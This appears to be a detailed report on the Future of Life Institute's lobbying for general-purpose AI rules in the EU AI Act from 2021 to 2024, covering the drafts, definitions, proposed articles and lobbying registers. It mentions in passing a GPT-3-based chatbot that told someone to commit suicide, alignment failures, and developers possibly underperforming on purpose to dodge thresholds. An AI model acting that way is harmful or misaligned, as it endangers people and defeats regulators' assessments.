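# The Future of Life Institute's lobbying for general-purpose AI rules in the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

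## The draft AI Act, the gap in it, and the institute that lobbied to fill it

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. General-purpose AI (GPAI), such as the language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, can do many different tasks, including ones its developer did not plan. The Commission's proposal contained no rules written for GPAI, but the final law has a chapter on it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, opened a Brussels office within months of the proposal and lobbied for the law to cover GPAI.

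### Duties that follow from purpose

The European Commission modelled its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) on product safety law, under which the maker of a toy or a lift must show that the product meets set requirements before selling it in the EU. Like other rules of that kind, the draft starts from what a product is for. It defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider has in mind, as the provider describes it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is whoever develops a system, or commissions one, to put it on the market or into service under its own name. The business or public body that then uses the system in its work is called the "user" in the draft and the "deployer" in the final law.

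The Commission sorted uses of AI by risk. It proposed to ban a handful, such as social scoring by public authorities. It mainly asked that people be told when they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a faked image, and it proposed only voluntary codes of conduct for most other AI. Nearly all the substantial requirements applied to high-risk systems.

A system counted as high-risk if it was a safety component of a product, or a product in its own right, that already needed an outside check under EU law, as many medical devices do. It also counted if its intended use was listed in the draft's Annex III, which had eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the courts. The entries under these broad headings were narrow. Those under employment, for example, included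 software for screening job applications and for deciding on promotions and dismissals. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, the preface to the proposal, says that a system's class depends on its specific purpose as well as its function. So a program that ranks documents would be high-risk if its maker sold it for ranking job applicants, but not if its maker sold it for ranking restaurant reviews.

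The provider of a high-risk system had a good deal to do before selling it:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life
- train the system on data that were relevant, representative, "free of errors and complete"
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs
- give people the means to oversee the system and stop it
- reach a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and security.

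The provider then had to put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against all these requirements, and in most cases enter it in an EU database. For many products, an accredited outside organisation called a "notified body" does this check, making it a third-party conformity assessment. For the uses listed in Annex III, the European Commission let providers do the check themselves, except for remote biometric identification. It argued that the sector was young and that expertise in auditing AI was still developing.

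### A recruitment tool on someone else's model

Suppose a large company trains a language model and sells access to it for no particular use. Customers have it draft emails, translate or summarise. A firm of ten people uses the model to build a tool that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, and sells the tool to employers for recruitment, which is on the draft Act's list of high-risk uses.

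Under the 2021 draft, the large company has declared no listed purpose, so its model is not high-risk and the duties do not apply to it. If it runs a chatbot, it must tell people that they are talking to a machine, but it has few other duties. The ten-person firm is the provider of a high-risk system and has every duty above, including several that concern things only the large company knows or controls. The firm has to vouch for training data that it did not collect and probably cannot see, and it has to document how the model was developed. If the model has learned to mark down women's CVs, the firm can test for that and try to work around it, but it cannot change how the model was trained.

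The Commission knew that firms would build on other companies' models, since it required their documentation to cover any use of pre-trained systems from third parties. Recital 60 said that suppliers of software, data and "pre-trained models" should cooperate with providers "as appropriate", but no article required them to. Recitals belong to the preamble, which explains a law and creates no obligations by itself. The recruitment firm could scale its quality management system to its small size, but it had to meet the same core requirements as any other provider. The employer who bought the tool had the lighter duties of following the instructions, watching for problems and keeping the logs.

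Other parts of the draft did not cover the large company either, and the overall effect was to push responsibility towards whoever chose the final use. Providers had to plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", and someone using a general model to sift CVs was foreseeable, but that duty applied only to systems that were already high-risk. The Commission could add entries to the high-risk list without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, so it could not have added general-purpose AI as such. If a second company changed the purpose of a high-risk system, Article 28 made that company the provider and released the original provider from its obligations.

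Regulating AI by its use can be defended because the firm that chooses the use knows the setting, and developers don't have to answer for every application anyone might think of. But this works only if each party can fix the problems it is responsible for, which is often not the case with a large pre-trained model.

The draft did not explicitly address general-purpose models, and a lawyer might have argued that it covered a model able to screen applicants because the model was in some sense meant for that use. The Mozilla Foundation, in *AI Experts Say GPAI Poses Serious Risk*, later described the original text as having "effectively exempted" the developers of general-purpose models from several requirements, which is the natural reading. The Council of the European Union, the first official drafter to take up the matter, settled it the same way. Under its compromise text of November 2021,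 *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, general-purpose systems had no intended purpose and triggered no requirements.

The law's drafters called it future-proof, yet it had this gap. *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces the gap to the white paper, a consultation document that the Commission published in February 2020 and that already judged risk by sector and intended use. They write that European officials had formed their picture of AI in the late 2010s from scandals about statistical software with a single purpose, such as COMPAS, a program that scored American defendants on their risk of reoffending. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model with no set purpose, came out in June 2020, ten months before the proposal, but the Commission kept the white paper's approach.

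This account is convincing about the origin of the gap but less convincing about when anyone noticed it. Boine and Rolnick say policymakers realised the problem after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But the Council's compromise text, which includes an article on general-purpose AI, is a year older, so somebody had raised the matter within seven months of the proposal.

### How the EU makes a law

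Generally, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, whose members are directly elected by EU citizens, and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the 27 national governments. The two decide on the AI Act "on an equal footing", according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), an official summary of the file. Both must approve the same text before it becomes law.

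In the Council of the European Union, governments take six-month turns holding the presidency, which drafts compromises. National officials go through the text in a working party, and the common negotiating position that governments eventually agree on is called a general approach. Slovenia held the first full presidency to work on the AI Act, in the second half of 2021. The Council records eight working-party meetings between July and mid-November, plus a series of online workshops. On 12 October, Slovenia gave the other governments two weeks to send written comments on the first 29 articles, and eighteen member states did. The presidency used these comments and the discussions to write a partial compromise, but ran out of time after Article 7 and handed the file on.

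In Parliament, the committee responsible for a proposal appoints a rapporteur, who drafts Parliament's version and steers it through. The other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to negotiate with the rapporteur. *Artificial intelligence act*, an early briefing on the proposal, lists the internal market committee as provisionally responsible, with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur and five shadow rapporteurs. Parliament later brought in the civil liberties committee on equal terms, and the European Parliament's *Draft Compromise Amendments on the Draft Report* (2023) name two rapporteurs, Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache. The full Parliament votes after the committees do.

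Parliament and Council then have two different texts, and their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions, called trilogues, to settle the final wording. The procedure helps lobbyists because a few identifiable people control the drafting at every stage. It also makes influence harder to trace afterwards, since the last and often decisive stage takes place in private.

Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, give most of the later dates in this timeline:

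- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- 29 November 2021: the Slovenian presidency circulates the first, partial compromise text in the Council.
- 6 December 2022: the Council adopts its general approach.
- 11 May 2023: Parliament's two lead committees vote for their version.
- 14 June 2023: the full Parliament adopts its negotiating position.
- 8 December 2023: the trilogue negotiators reach a political deal after a 36-hour session.
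- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.
- 21 May 2024: the Council approves it.
- 12 July 2024: the EU publishes the law in its Official Journal.
- 1 August 2024: the Act enters into force.

The rules on general-purpose AI began to apply a year after that, on 2 August 2025. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than a week before the Council adopted its general approach and more than six months before Parliament adopted its position.

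The terminology changed between drafts. Up to 2022, the drafters used the term general-purpose AI "systems". In 2023 Parliament added the term foundation model, for a broadly trained model on which other companies build products. The negotiators dropped that term from the final law, which deals mainly with general-purpose AI "models". Gstrein and colleagues quote the definition, under which such a model displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its provider puts it on the market. That last clause cuts the link to intended purpose for these models. The most capable of them may also pose systemic risk, the Act's term for risk on a large scale, and their providers have extra duties. The rest of the Act still relies mostly on intended purpose.

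### FLI comes to Brussels

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014. On its website about the AI Act, FLI describes its work as reducing "large-scale, extreme risks from transformative technologies". The most extreme are existential risks, events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It pursues this work through grants, public education and lobbying. It says its two priorities in Europe are the beneficial development of AI and rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. Its donors, including Elon Musk, later became an issue.

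FLI had addressed the Commission before it had an office in Brussels. Its *Foresight in AI Regulation Open Letter* (2020) is dated 14 June, the day the consultation on the white paper closed. More than a hundred people signed it, most of them academics, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories backed rules for AI in high-risk areas and warned the Commission that companies would try to weaken them. Above all, they asked it to legislate for the forms AI was likely to take as well as for the AI of the day. They wrote that future systems would be "more capable, more flexible, more general".

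With hindsight, that comes close to describing what the draft would miss. It is also very broad. The letter contains no definition of general-purpose AI, no proposed article and nothing about which companies in a chain should carry which duties. On this point it had no visible effect on the proposal, which came out ten months later and followed the same logic as the white paper.

The letter drew criticism. Three weeks later, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that generally opposes new technology rules, published *EU Policymakers Should Ignore AI Concern Trolls* (2020). ITIF thought AI extremely unlikely to become anything near "intelligent" in the foreseeable future. That forecast has aged badly, but its legal argument has held up better. ITIF argued that existing product safety, liability and discrimination law already applied to most AI,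 and that governments should do no more than adjust such laws where needed. Whether AI needed its own law, and how extensive that law should be, stayed in dispute until the last trilogue.

FLI also sent the Commission feedback on the white paper itself, according to its project page, *Strengthening the European Union AI Act*. The Commission counted 1,215 contributions, including 352 from companies and business associations and 129 from non-governmental organisations. Other respondents shared FLI's particular concerns. Haydn Belfield, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, some of them at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, submitted *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI* (2020), and the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford submitted *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Belfield and Hernández-Orallo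 had also signed FLI's letter, and people in this small field often asked for similar things at the same time.

The Brussels office opened in mid-2021 and had a team of three, according to the Armenian news site NEWS.am, which summarised a Politico article. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat who had been posted to Iraq, had joined that May, a month after the proposal. Brakel was FLI's director for European policy before becoming its director of policy worldwide. Risto Uuk, who led the research on EU policy, had worked for the World Economic Forum, researched trustworthy AI for the Commission, and supported work on European AI policy at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. FLI entered the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of organisations that try to influence its institutions.

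The new office started quickly. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported in its *FLI Summer 2021 Newsletter* (2021) that it had answered an EU consultation on liability for harm from AI. Its *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August, fifteen weeks after the Commission's proposal and almost four months before the Slovenian compromise. FLI was therefore working on the Act before the Council put anything about general-purpose AI into a draft.

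FLI's early start is weak evidence of influence by itself. Its requests are easy to establish because it published its papers, but its other lobbying is harder to trace because much of it would have happened in conversations that nobody has to report. Its effect on the law is the hardest to establish. FLI wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI, and the law now does, but other groups wanted that too, and ChatGPT's release halfway through the process changed what politicians thought the law was about. A fair claim that FLI influenced a change would need to show that FLI asked for it beforehand, that the request and the change closely match in substance or wording, that FLI had a route to someone drafting the law, and that there is some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway.

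## What FLI asked for in its position papers, 2021 to 2023

FLI's first paper on the AI Act was the feedback that Mark Brakel submitted in August 2021 on the Commission's proposal. It made ten recommendations under three headings: the full and future risks of AI, fundamental rights, and innovation in Europe. Two reading notes on an AI ethics site in Utrecht, *Brakel2021FLIPosition* and *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct*, quote some of its main passages.

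"Future AI systems will be even more generalised than GPT-3," FLI wrote in the recommendation closest to general-purpose AI. It concluded that the law should require a complete risk assessment of all of a system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses. The Commission's draft required providers to consider misuse only if a system's stated purpose had already put it in the high-risk class, whereas FLI wanted them to consider the whole range of uses first. In its summer newsletter, FLI gave the example of an AI that the draft covered when it assessed students' performance, but not when it made biased recommendations in teaching materials.

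The change would have mattered to a large company whose language model ends up inside a recruitment tool. Sorting job applications is an obvious use of a language model, so the company would have had to assess that use even if it never advertised it. *Brakel2021FLIPosition* objected that a general system has endless foreseeable misuses, such as an image generator imitating a living artist, and that no law could address them all. EU product safety law has long required manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" use, but products such as toys and lifts have far fewer foreseeable uses than general-purpose AI.

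FLI also wanted the law to take account of harm to society. It argued that a system can do negligible harm to each person and still do serious harm overall, as when a campaign targets voters with tailored adverts. The draft mostly tested for risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a small nudge to each of several million voters would barely count under that test. A month later, Smuha (2021) made the academic case in *Beyond the Individual*, distinguishing societal harm from harm to individuals and groups and arguing that policymakers often overlook it. FLI cited Smuha's work the following year. *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct* agrees with FLI about the problem but criticizes FLI for offering little practical solution. The criticism is fair, since it is hard to see how one provider could measure its share of a harm that only appears across a whole electorate.

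Some of FLI's other requests were less realistic. It suggested that the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which the Commission had proposed as an advisory body, should be able to update the Act "on its own and without restrictions". Parliament and Council may delegate only non-essential changes to a law, and only to the Commission. By March 2022 FLI was asking only that the Board monitor general-purpose AI and recommend changes.

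### Draft articles for general-purpose AI

The Slovenian compromise of November 2021 exempted general-purpose AI in a new Article 52a, which gave FLI a specific text to oppose. FLI published *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* in March 2022, with replacement wording for the law. A shorter paper in May repeated the parts on general-purpose AI.

FLI adopted the Slovenian presidency's definition almost word for word. It describes a general-purpose AI system as one that can perform "generally applicable functions" such as recognising images or speech, generating audio or video, detecting patterns, answering questions and translating. FLI added that the system can have multiple intended and unintended purposes. Unlike the presidency, FLI wanted the law to cover such systems by default, because companies can apply software to a new field much faster than the EU can pass a law.

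FLI explained the definition with an example from image recognition. A system that spots signs of skin cancer has an intended purpose, as does one that spots potholes in roads. A system that can do both has two quite different purposes, and a general-purpose system can have many more, plus uses that nobody intended. The example is easy to follow but illustrates the wrong problem. The Commission's draft could not handle a system whose maker declares no purpose, but it could have handled one for skin cancer and potholes, because the maker would declare both purposes and the medical one would trigger the strict rules.

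The new Article 4a would have given every provider of a general-purpose system six duties:

- meet the requirements of Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- meet the draft's other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible"
- assess the reasonably foreseeable misuse of the system
- give users and others in the supply chain instructions and information about its safety
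- check regularly for new risks, including any that come to light in novel uses
- register the system in the EU database.

These duties would have applied whether or not anyone used the system for something on the high-risk list. The loose wording of the second duty is understandable, because some high-risk requirements make little sense without a particular use. For example, a developer can't arrange for people to oversee hiring decisions if it doesn't know that a customer is using the system for hiring. But the wording also left a reluctant developer plenty of room to argue about what was possible.

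FLI gave two main reasons for Article 4a. The first was that a single flaw in a general-purpose system can spread to every product that companies build on it. It cited research showing that one such system had an anti-Muslim bias, which could pass into news articles, educational materials and chatbots, and might be discovered only when small firms experimented with the system. The second was that European companies building on mainly American systems could not understand the full risks. FLI argued that developers were best placed to foresee uses and misuses, though it accepted that they could not foresee all of them.

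Article 4b was the most demanding of the three. Before selling a general-purpose system, its provider would have had to put it through a conformity assessment "with the involvement of a notified body". The assessors would have examined the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. If the system passed, the provider would have signed an EU declaration of conformity and attached the CE mark.

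This was stricter than the Commission's proposal for most high-risk uses. The firm selling the recruitment tool could have checked its own product, while the company that trained the underlying model would have needed an outside assessor, even if all its customers only used the model to draft emails. FLI justified the difference by arguing that many companies depend on each model, so one check on the developer would save work for hundreds of others. It also claimed that outside assessment would "guarantee" to European users that the systems were accurate, robust and able to withstand cyberattacks. No inspection can guarantee that, especially for systems that FLI itself described as prone to surprising their developers.

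Article 4c dealt with companies further down the supply chain. Under Article 28 of the Commission's draft, another company became the provider of a high-risk system if it sold the system under its own name, changed its intended purpose or modified it substantially. In the last two cases, the original provider was no longer considered the provider. FLI's version made the other company "one of the providers", so the recruitment firm and the model's developer could both be responsible.

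FLI drafted this article poorly. Its second sentence makes the developer the provider "unless the Article 28 conditions apply", which the developer's lawyers could have read to mean that their client stopped being the provider as soon as someone else adapted the model. But the justification printed below the article shows that FLI wanted several companies to be able to count as providers at once, including the original developers, "almost exclusively large multinational companies headquartered in the US or China".

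The March paper also proposed a way to widen the high-risk list, which could have brought in more uses of general-purpose systems. The Commission could add a use only if it fell within one of the eight areas and was at least as risky as the uses already listed. FLI suggested that meeting either condition should be enough. That would have let the Commission go beyond the eight areas, as FLI intended, but read literally it would also have let the Commission list a harmless use that fell within one of them. FLI said the European consumer organisation BEUC also wanted more flexibility.

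Most of FLI's other requests applied to AI in general. FLI wanted a right for citizens to complain to a regulator, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, an EU-wide scheme for testing new products under supervision, and a ban on manipulation that covered significant harm to society as well as to individuals. It noted that several of these ideas were already circulating in Parliament. It credited Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, with proposing an earlier version of its approach to general-purpose AI in a draft opinion for the legal affairs committee.

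### Which systems are general?

FLI staff soon criticised the official definition that FLI had borrowed. Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022) argued in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* that it covered many systems with a fixed purpose and so defeated the point of having a definition. The working paper is dated 5 October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

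The problem was the word "functions". Recognising images is a generally applicable function because hospitals, road authorities and supermarkets can all use it, but a system that only classifies images is not general in any interesting sense. Gutierrez and colleagues wrote that a system might be general by its abilities (such as language or vision), the sectors it serves, the tasks it performs or the outputs it produces. An image classifier might be general by sector but narrow by the other three measures. They also distinguished generality from capability. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was highly capable but narrow, while another system might do many things badly.

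The proposed definition is based on tasks. A system is general-purpose if it can accomplish a range of distinct tasks, or be adapted to do so, "including some for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". Developers choose a fixed-purpose system's tasks before training it, but choose a general-purpose system's tasks afterwards. GPT-3, for example, was trained to predict the next word in a text, and people then adapted it to translate and to write code. A voice assistant that combines separately trained functions would not qualify, however many it had.

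This definition is better than the one FLI proposed in March and May. It leaves out the pothole detector and most other image software, and it captures what made general-purpose systems hard for the Commission's draft to handle. But it depends on what a developer "intentionally" trained a system to do, so a company that deliberately trains one model on a thousand tasks could argue that it intended all of them.

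Four of the paper's five authors (Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, Anthony Aguirre, Risto Uuk and Claire Boine) worked for FLI while writing it. The fifth, Matija Franklin, was a doctoral student at University College London. The working paper's web page listed FLI as an affiliation for the first three but listed only two universities for Boine. Boine's tie to FLI appeared in the disclosure statement of the later journal version. Boine also wrote, with Rolnick, the account of how the Commission came to overlook general-purpose AI, so that account comes partly from someone who had worked for FLI.

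The group made the same case on a website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). In *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, they warned that without a clear definition, responsibility for safety might fall to nobody or to "parties unable to uphold their duties". According to *Regulating AI in Undefined Terms*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, companies, non-profits and government agencies at a roundtable where Aguirre spoke generally agreed that the proposed definition was too broad and vague.

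A definition by tasks still leaves the question of what counts as a distinct task. Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023), in *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, took this up in June 2023, with Alex Tamkin of Stanford joining the two FLI researchers. They noted that the Council's wording might cover even linear regression, the statistical method of fitting a straight line to data, and they compared four tests of generality:

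- **Quantity:** how many tasks from an agreed list the system could perform. The lists they found ranged from 213 tasks in a benchmark for language models to 19,500 in an American database of occupations.
- **Performance:** how well it performs them. A basic autocomplete program could in theory write a whole report, but not one worth reading.
- **Adaptability:** how easily it takes on a new task with few examples or none. Players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, found prompts that gave them the use of everything GPT-3 could do.
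- **Emergence:** whether it develops abilities that nobody trained into it as it grows.

Uuk and colleagues proposed that passing an agreed threshold on any one of the four should be enough to class a system as general-purpose. They did not set the thresholds, so two years after its first paper on the Act, FLI could explain what made a system general but still had no number for regulators to apply. Uuk and colleagues also warned that companies might deliberately underperform to stay below a threshold, and conceded that nobody can reliably predict emergence.

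### The argument from small firms

FLI's leading argument for regulating developers was that it would help small European companies. Its May 2022 paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, opens the case for regulation with this point and credits it to ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI. FLI argued that if the Act left out general-purpose systems, the companies using them would bear the whole burden of compliance. Small firms might find compliance too burdensome or technically impossible, and lose access to the best AI. Even with the developer's help, they would be fully responsible for any damage and have no proper means of redress against the developer.

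ALLAI (2023) had also argued that the potential impact of general systems made it reasonable to ask developers to try to foresee their uses, as product safety law already does. This was its answer to the objection that developers cannot know what their customers will do with such systems, and FLI's third duty under Article 4a uses the same idea.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, an association of small firms, agreed with FLI about the problem. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* called it impossible for small companies to guarantee that an upstream developer had managed risk and quality properly, and said they would face heavy costs and depend entirely on that developer's good faith. This is better evidence than FLI's own word because the association speaks for the firms FLI said it wanted to help. But the association asked for less than FLI did. It wanted providers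 of "cutting-edge" systems, such as large language models, to carry a "fair share of the burden" and make their systems conform "as much as possible" before sale. That request resembles Article 4a and is much weaker than Article 4b.

The Mozilla Foundation took a similar position to FLI on who should carry the duties. Its *How the EU Can Take On General Purpose AI* called for each obligation to rest with whoever could best meet it, and opposed placing them all on either the original developer or the company adapting the system.

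The principle had support from people with different interests, but it is less certain that FLI's articles would have delivered the benefit. Under them, the firm with the recruitment tool would have had a model assessed by an outside body, along with instructions and safety information. As the provider of a high-risk system, it would still have had to do its own conformity assessment and show that the training data met the Act's standards, but FLI's text gave it no right to see those data. The text also had no rule that the developer's certificate would count towards the firm's own compliance. Without one, the firm might have paid more for a certified model and then repeated much of the paperwork. Neither of the 2022 papers with draft articles contains an estimate of what small firms would save.

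The definition was also a problem. Uuk and colleagues cite a December 2022 survey in which 45% of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose AI under the Council's draft, and another 13% were not sure. Many had probably misjudged, since the wording was vague and some may only have been building on other companies' models. But FLI's March and May papers used nearly the same wording as the Council and required an outside assessment of systems that met the definition. If even a fraction of those start-ups were right, FLI's articles would have put its heaviest duty on the companies it meant to relieve. The narrower definition of October 2022 partly fixes this, and the argument about small firms depends on it.

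FLI used the term "general-purpose AI" loosely in its May paper. The paper lists GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 among the most influential examples, but also AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft II. A second version, also headed *General Purpose AI and the AI Act*, has a list more than twice as long, with an entry that just reads "Robotics".

FLI could also reply that the duties would fall on foreign companies, since hardly any European ones were developing such systems. It set out the evidence in *Emerging Non-European Monopolies in the Global AI Market* (November 2022), which surveys the market and contains no draft articles. The paper's main claim is that European companies were not building general-purpose AI and were unlikely to start soon because they lacked money, data and computing power. They would rely on foreign systems, as the Dutch messaging company MessageBird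 and the Finnish email-writing service Flowrite already relied on GPT-3.

FLI knew of only two European efforts: LEAM, a project to build large European models, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha, which had raised €28.3 million in 2021. The American company Anthropic raised $580 million in 2022. FLI put the cost of developing a leading system at more than $9 million to $35 million. The top figure was for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program. The estimates for training large language models were about $9 million for DeepMind's Gopher and between $9 million and $17 million for Google's PaLM.

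FLI was right about where most of the leading systems came from but too confident that this would continue. The French company Mistral was founded in April 2023, five months after the paper, and released its first language model that September. Once Europe had a developer of its own to protect, rules for developers no longer seemed to affect only American companies. Dependence on foreign companies could also support the opposite conclusion, that Europe should regulate developers lightly until it has more of its own.

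### The trilogue paper of July 2023

By the summer of 2023, Parliament and Council each had a position that covered general-purpose AI, so FLI could choose between them article by article. Brakel and Uuk (2023) addressed *FLI Position Paper* to the negotiators. The two welcomed much of both texts, especially Parliament's, and asked for changes on five main points.

FLI first asked for Parliament's obligations for foundation models to apply to all general-purpose AI systems. It preferred the Council's single category, with a new definition that closely followed the October 2022 paper. Brakel and Uuk feared that two classes with different burdens would change how companies did business. For example, a developer might temporarily stop European firms from building on its model just to keep the model out of the stricter class. They also objected to Parliament's phrase "broad data at scale", because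 a developer might one day train a general-purpose system mostly in simulated environments.

To show the problem, the paper classified some leading systems. It counted GPT-4 as a foundation model but excluded Anthropic's Claude, on the grounds that Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product. This was wrong, since Anthropic was already letting other companies build on Claude. But the mistake lends some support to the paper's point that a legal distinction based on a company's business model is hard to apply.

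Their second request, which was new, was that providers run "know your customer" checks, like those used in banking, throughout a system's life. A provider would have to record how each business customer planned to use and modify the system, then check regularly that the customer was keeping to those plans. A provider that found a risk would have to act, for example by asking the customer to change how it used the system or by withdrawing access. FLI expected the checks to cover a limited number of customers, and noted that Microsoft had proposed a version of them and that OpenAI was in favour.

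This clause is in tension with FLI's argument about small firms. In 2022 FLI had complained that companies building on general-purpose systems were wholly dependent on the developers. The new clause would require the same companies to tell a developer their plans, and would let the developer, which might well be a competitor, cut them off. To limit this risk, FLI proposed a recital saying that the checks should be proportionate, respect trade secrets and give developers no information that could raise competition concerns. But these safeguards were only in the recital, while the duty to check was in the article. The clause also makes no exception for open-source systems, which FLI's definition expressly included. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download has no list of customers to check and no access to withdraw.

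FLI's third request was for the outside assessment it had wanted since 2022. The Council's text now included a conformity assessment for general-purpose AI, but let providers carry it out themselves. Brakel and Uuk asked for a notified body to do it, as in the old Article 4b, and to check for possible use in weapons, unethical behaviour, dangerous capabilities and systemic risks to society. A provider would get its certificate only if it showed that it had adequately reduced the risks and disclosed any that remained. They pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both acknowledged the need for independent audits before a release. They did not say who in Europe could do the work, although the Commission had raised the lack of auditing expertise in 2021 and tests for dangerous capabilities were newer still.

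FLI also wanted the negotiators to delete the exemption in the Council's Article 4c (unrelated to the Article 4c that FLI had drafted). It freed a provider from its obligations if its instructions excluded all high-risk uses, unless the provider had sufficient reason to think that someone might misuse the system. A developer could write "not for use in recruitment" in the manual and leave the recruitment firm with all the obligations. FLI called this a loophole for the best-resourced companies in the world. The objection is strong, because the exemption brought back intended purpose by making the rules depend again on what the provider wrote about its system. The misuse condition limited the damage somewhat, but it invited arguments over what a provider had reason to believe.

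The last of the five requests was for a strong central regulator. Parliament had proposed an AI Office, and FLI wanted it to be an independent EU agency that held regular talks with developers and included civil society in them. Developers would have to tell the office about their release plans for systems still in development. Independent researchers vetted by the office would get access to advanced models. FLI drew a comparison with social media, whose effects on society were still poorly understood years after launch because outsiders could not study the algorithms.

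Brakel and Uuk also asked Parliament and Council to write the rules into the Act rather than leave the detail to the Commission's implementing acts. They repeated the 2021 request to count harm to "society as a whole", this time as an addition to Parliament's definition of significant risk.

### Arguments before and after ChatGPT

None of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) position papers from March 2022 to July 2023 mentions human extinction. The harms FLI listed in 2022 were ones that researchers had already observed in existing systems: extremist content, bias against Muslims, leaks of personal data, and a chatbot built on GPT-3 that had told someone to commit suicide. FLI presented these alongside its arguments about small firms and foreign dependence. Its August 2021 feedback also cited anti-Muslim bias, and its newsletter's account of that feedback covers addictive advertising and unfairness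 in schools. The same issue announced a $25 million grant programme to reduce existential risk.

The papers do not show whether FLI was hiding that its real concern was extreme risks, though it was open about its interest in them elsewhere. Anyone proposing amendments to the AI Act had good reason to use the Act's own vocabulary of health, safety and fundamental rights, and few officials in early 2022 would have had much patience for a paper about extinction. The measures would have suited both sets of concerns, since a regulator worried about either bias or catastrophe could want developers to assess misuse, pass an outside inspection and keep watching for new abilities. The two regulators would disagree about which systems to cover, because a modest model can be badly biased without being dangerous on a larger scale.

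Even before ChatGPT, FLI hinted at a concern with future systems. Its complaint in 2021 was about systems more general than GPT-3. In March 2022 it noted that GPT-3 had unexpectedly been able to do calculations, and that larger systems would probably perform other "unexpected and potentially risky tasks". It argued that the AI Board should therefore monitor the technology.

After ChatGPT's release, FLI relied much more on the same observation in its argument. Brakel and Uuk still wrote about bias, small firms and American dominance, and they added disinformation and elections. They also warned that general-purpose AI could let non-state groups cheaply develop chemical, biological and cyber weapons. They mentioned "technical alignment failures", in which a system causes harm because its developers failed to give it the goals they intended. They described growing model capabilities as a step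 towards AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, a view they attributed to the companies building it. They wanted the law to cover systems that take actions as well as generate text, and cited chemists who had adapted a language model to synthesise molecules.

By then, a position paper could cite prominent figures from the AI industry to support a warning about powerful AI that might have sounded eccentric in Brussels in 2021. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in May 2023 and warned publicly about AI, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that his company was a little scared of its own technology. Brakel and Uuk cited both in their opening paragraph.

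## What lobbying registers and meeting records show

The EU and Germany both keep public registers meant to reveal lobbyists' contacts with lawmakers. FLI appears in both, but most of the detail it declared dates from after negotiators had settled the AI Act's text.

### How the EU register works

Parliament, the Council and the Commission run the Transparency Register jointly under the European Union's *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021* (2021). They call it mandatory, but lobbyists have to register only if they want certain kinds of access to the institutions. The EU Transparency Register's *Guidelines* allow commissioners and the members of their private offices, called cabinets, to meet only registered lobbyists. An organisation also has to register before it can speak at a parliamentary committee hearing or apply for long-term passes to Parliament. FLI registered on 24 June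 2021, the month after Brakel started work.

Under the agreement, lobbying includes holding meetings, answering consultations, running campaigns, organising open letters, carrying out research and writing position papers or amendments, if the aim is to influence EU policy. FLI's academic-looking papers on how to define general-purpose AI therefore probably counted as lobbying too.

Answering an official's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise does not count, and neither do chance encounters or purely social meetings. The exception for expertise could matter a lot for an organisation with researchers on its staff. If an adviser to one of Parliament's negotiators had phoned Uuk to ask how to tell a general-purpose system from an ordinary one, the answer might have shaped the text more than any formal meeting, and FLI would probably not have had to report it.

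Lobbyists write their own entries and are responsible for their accuracy. A joint secretariat, staffed by the transparency units of the three institutions, screens each new application and checks data quality. It can ask for supporting documents, investigate complaints, suspend or remove an entry, and in serious cases ban an organisation from registering again for up to two years. The rules do not require it to audit registrants' accounts.

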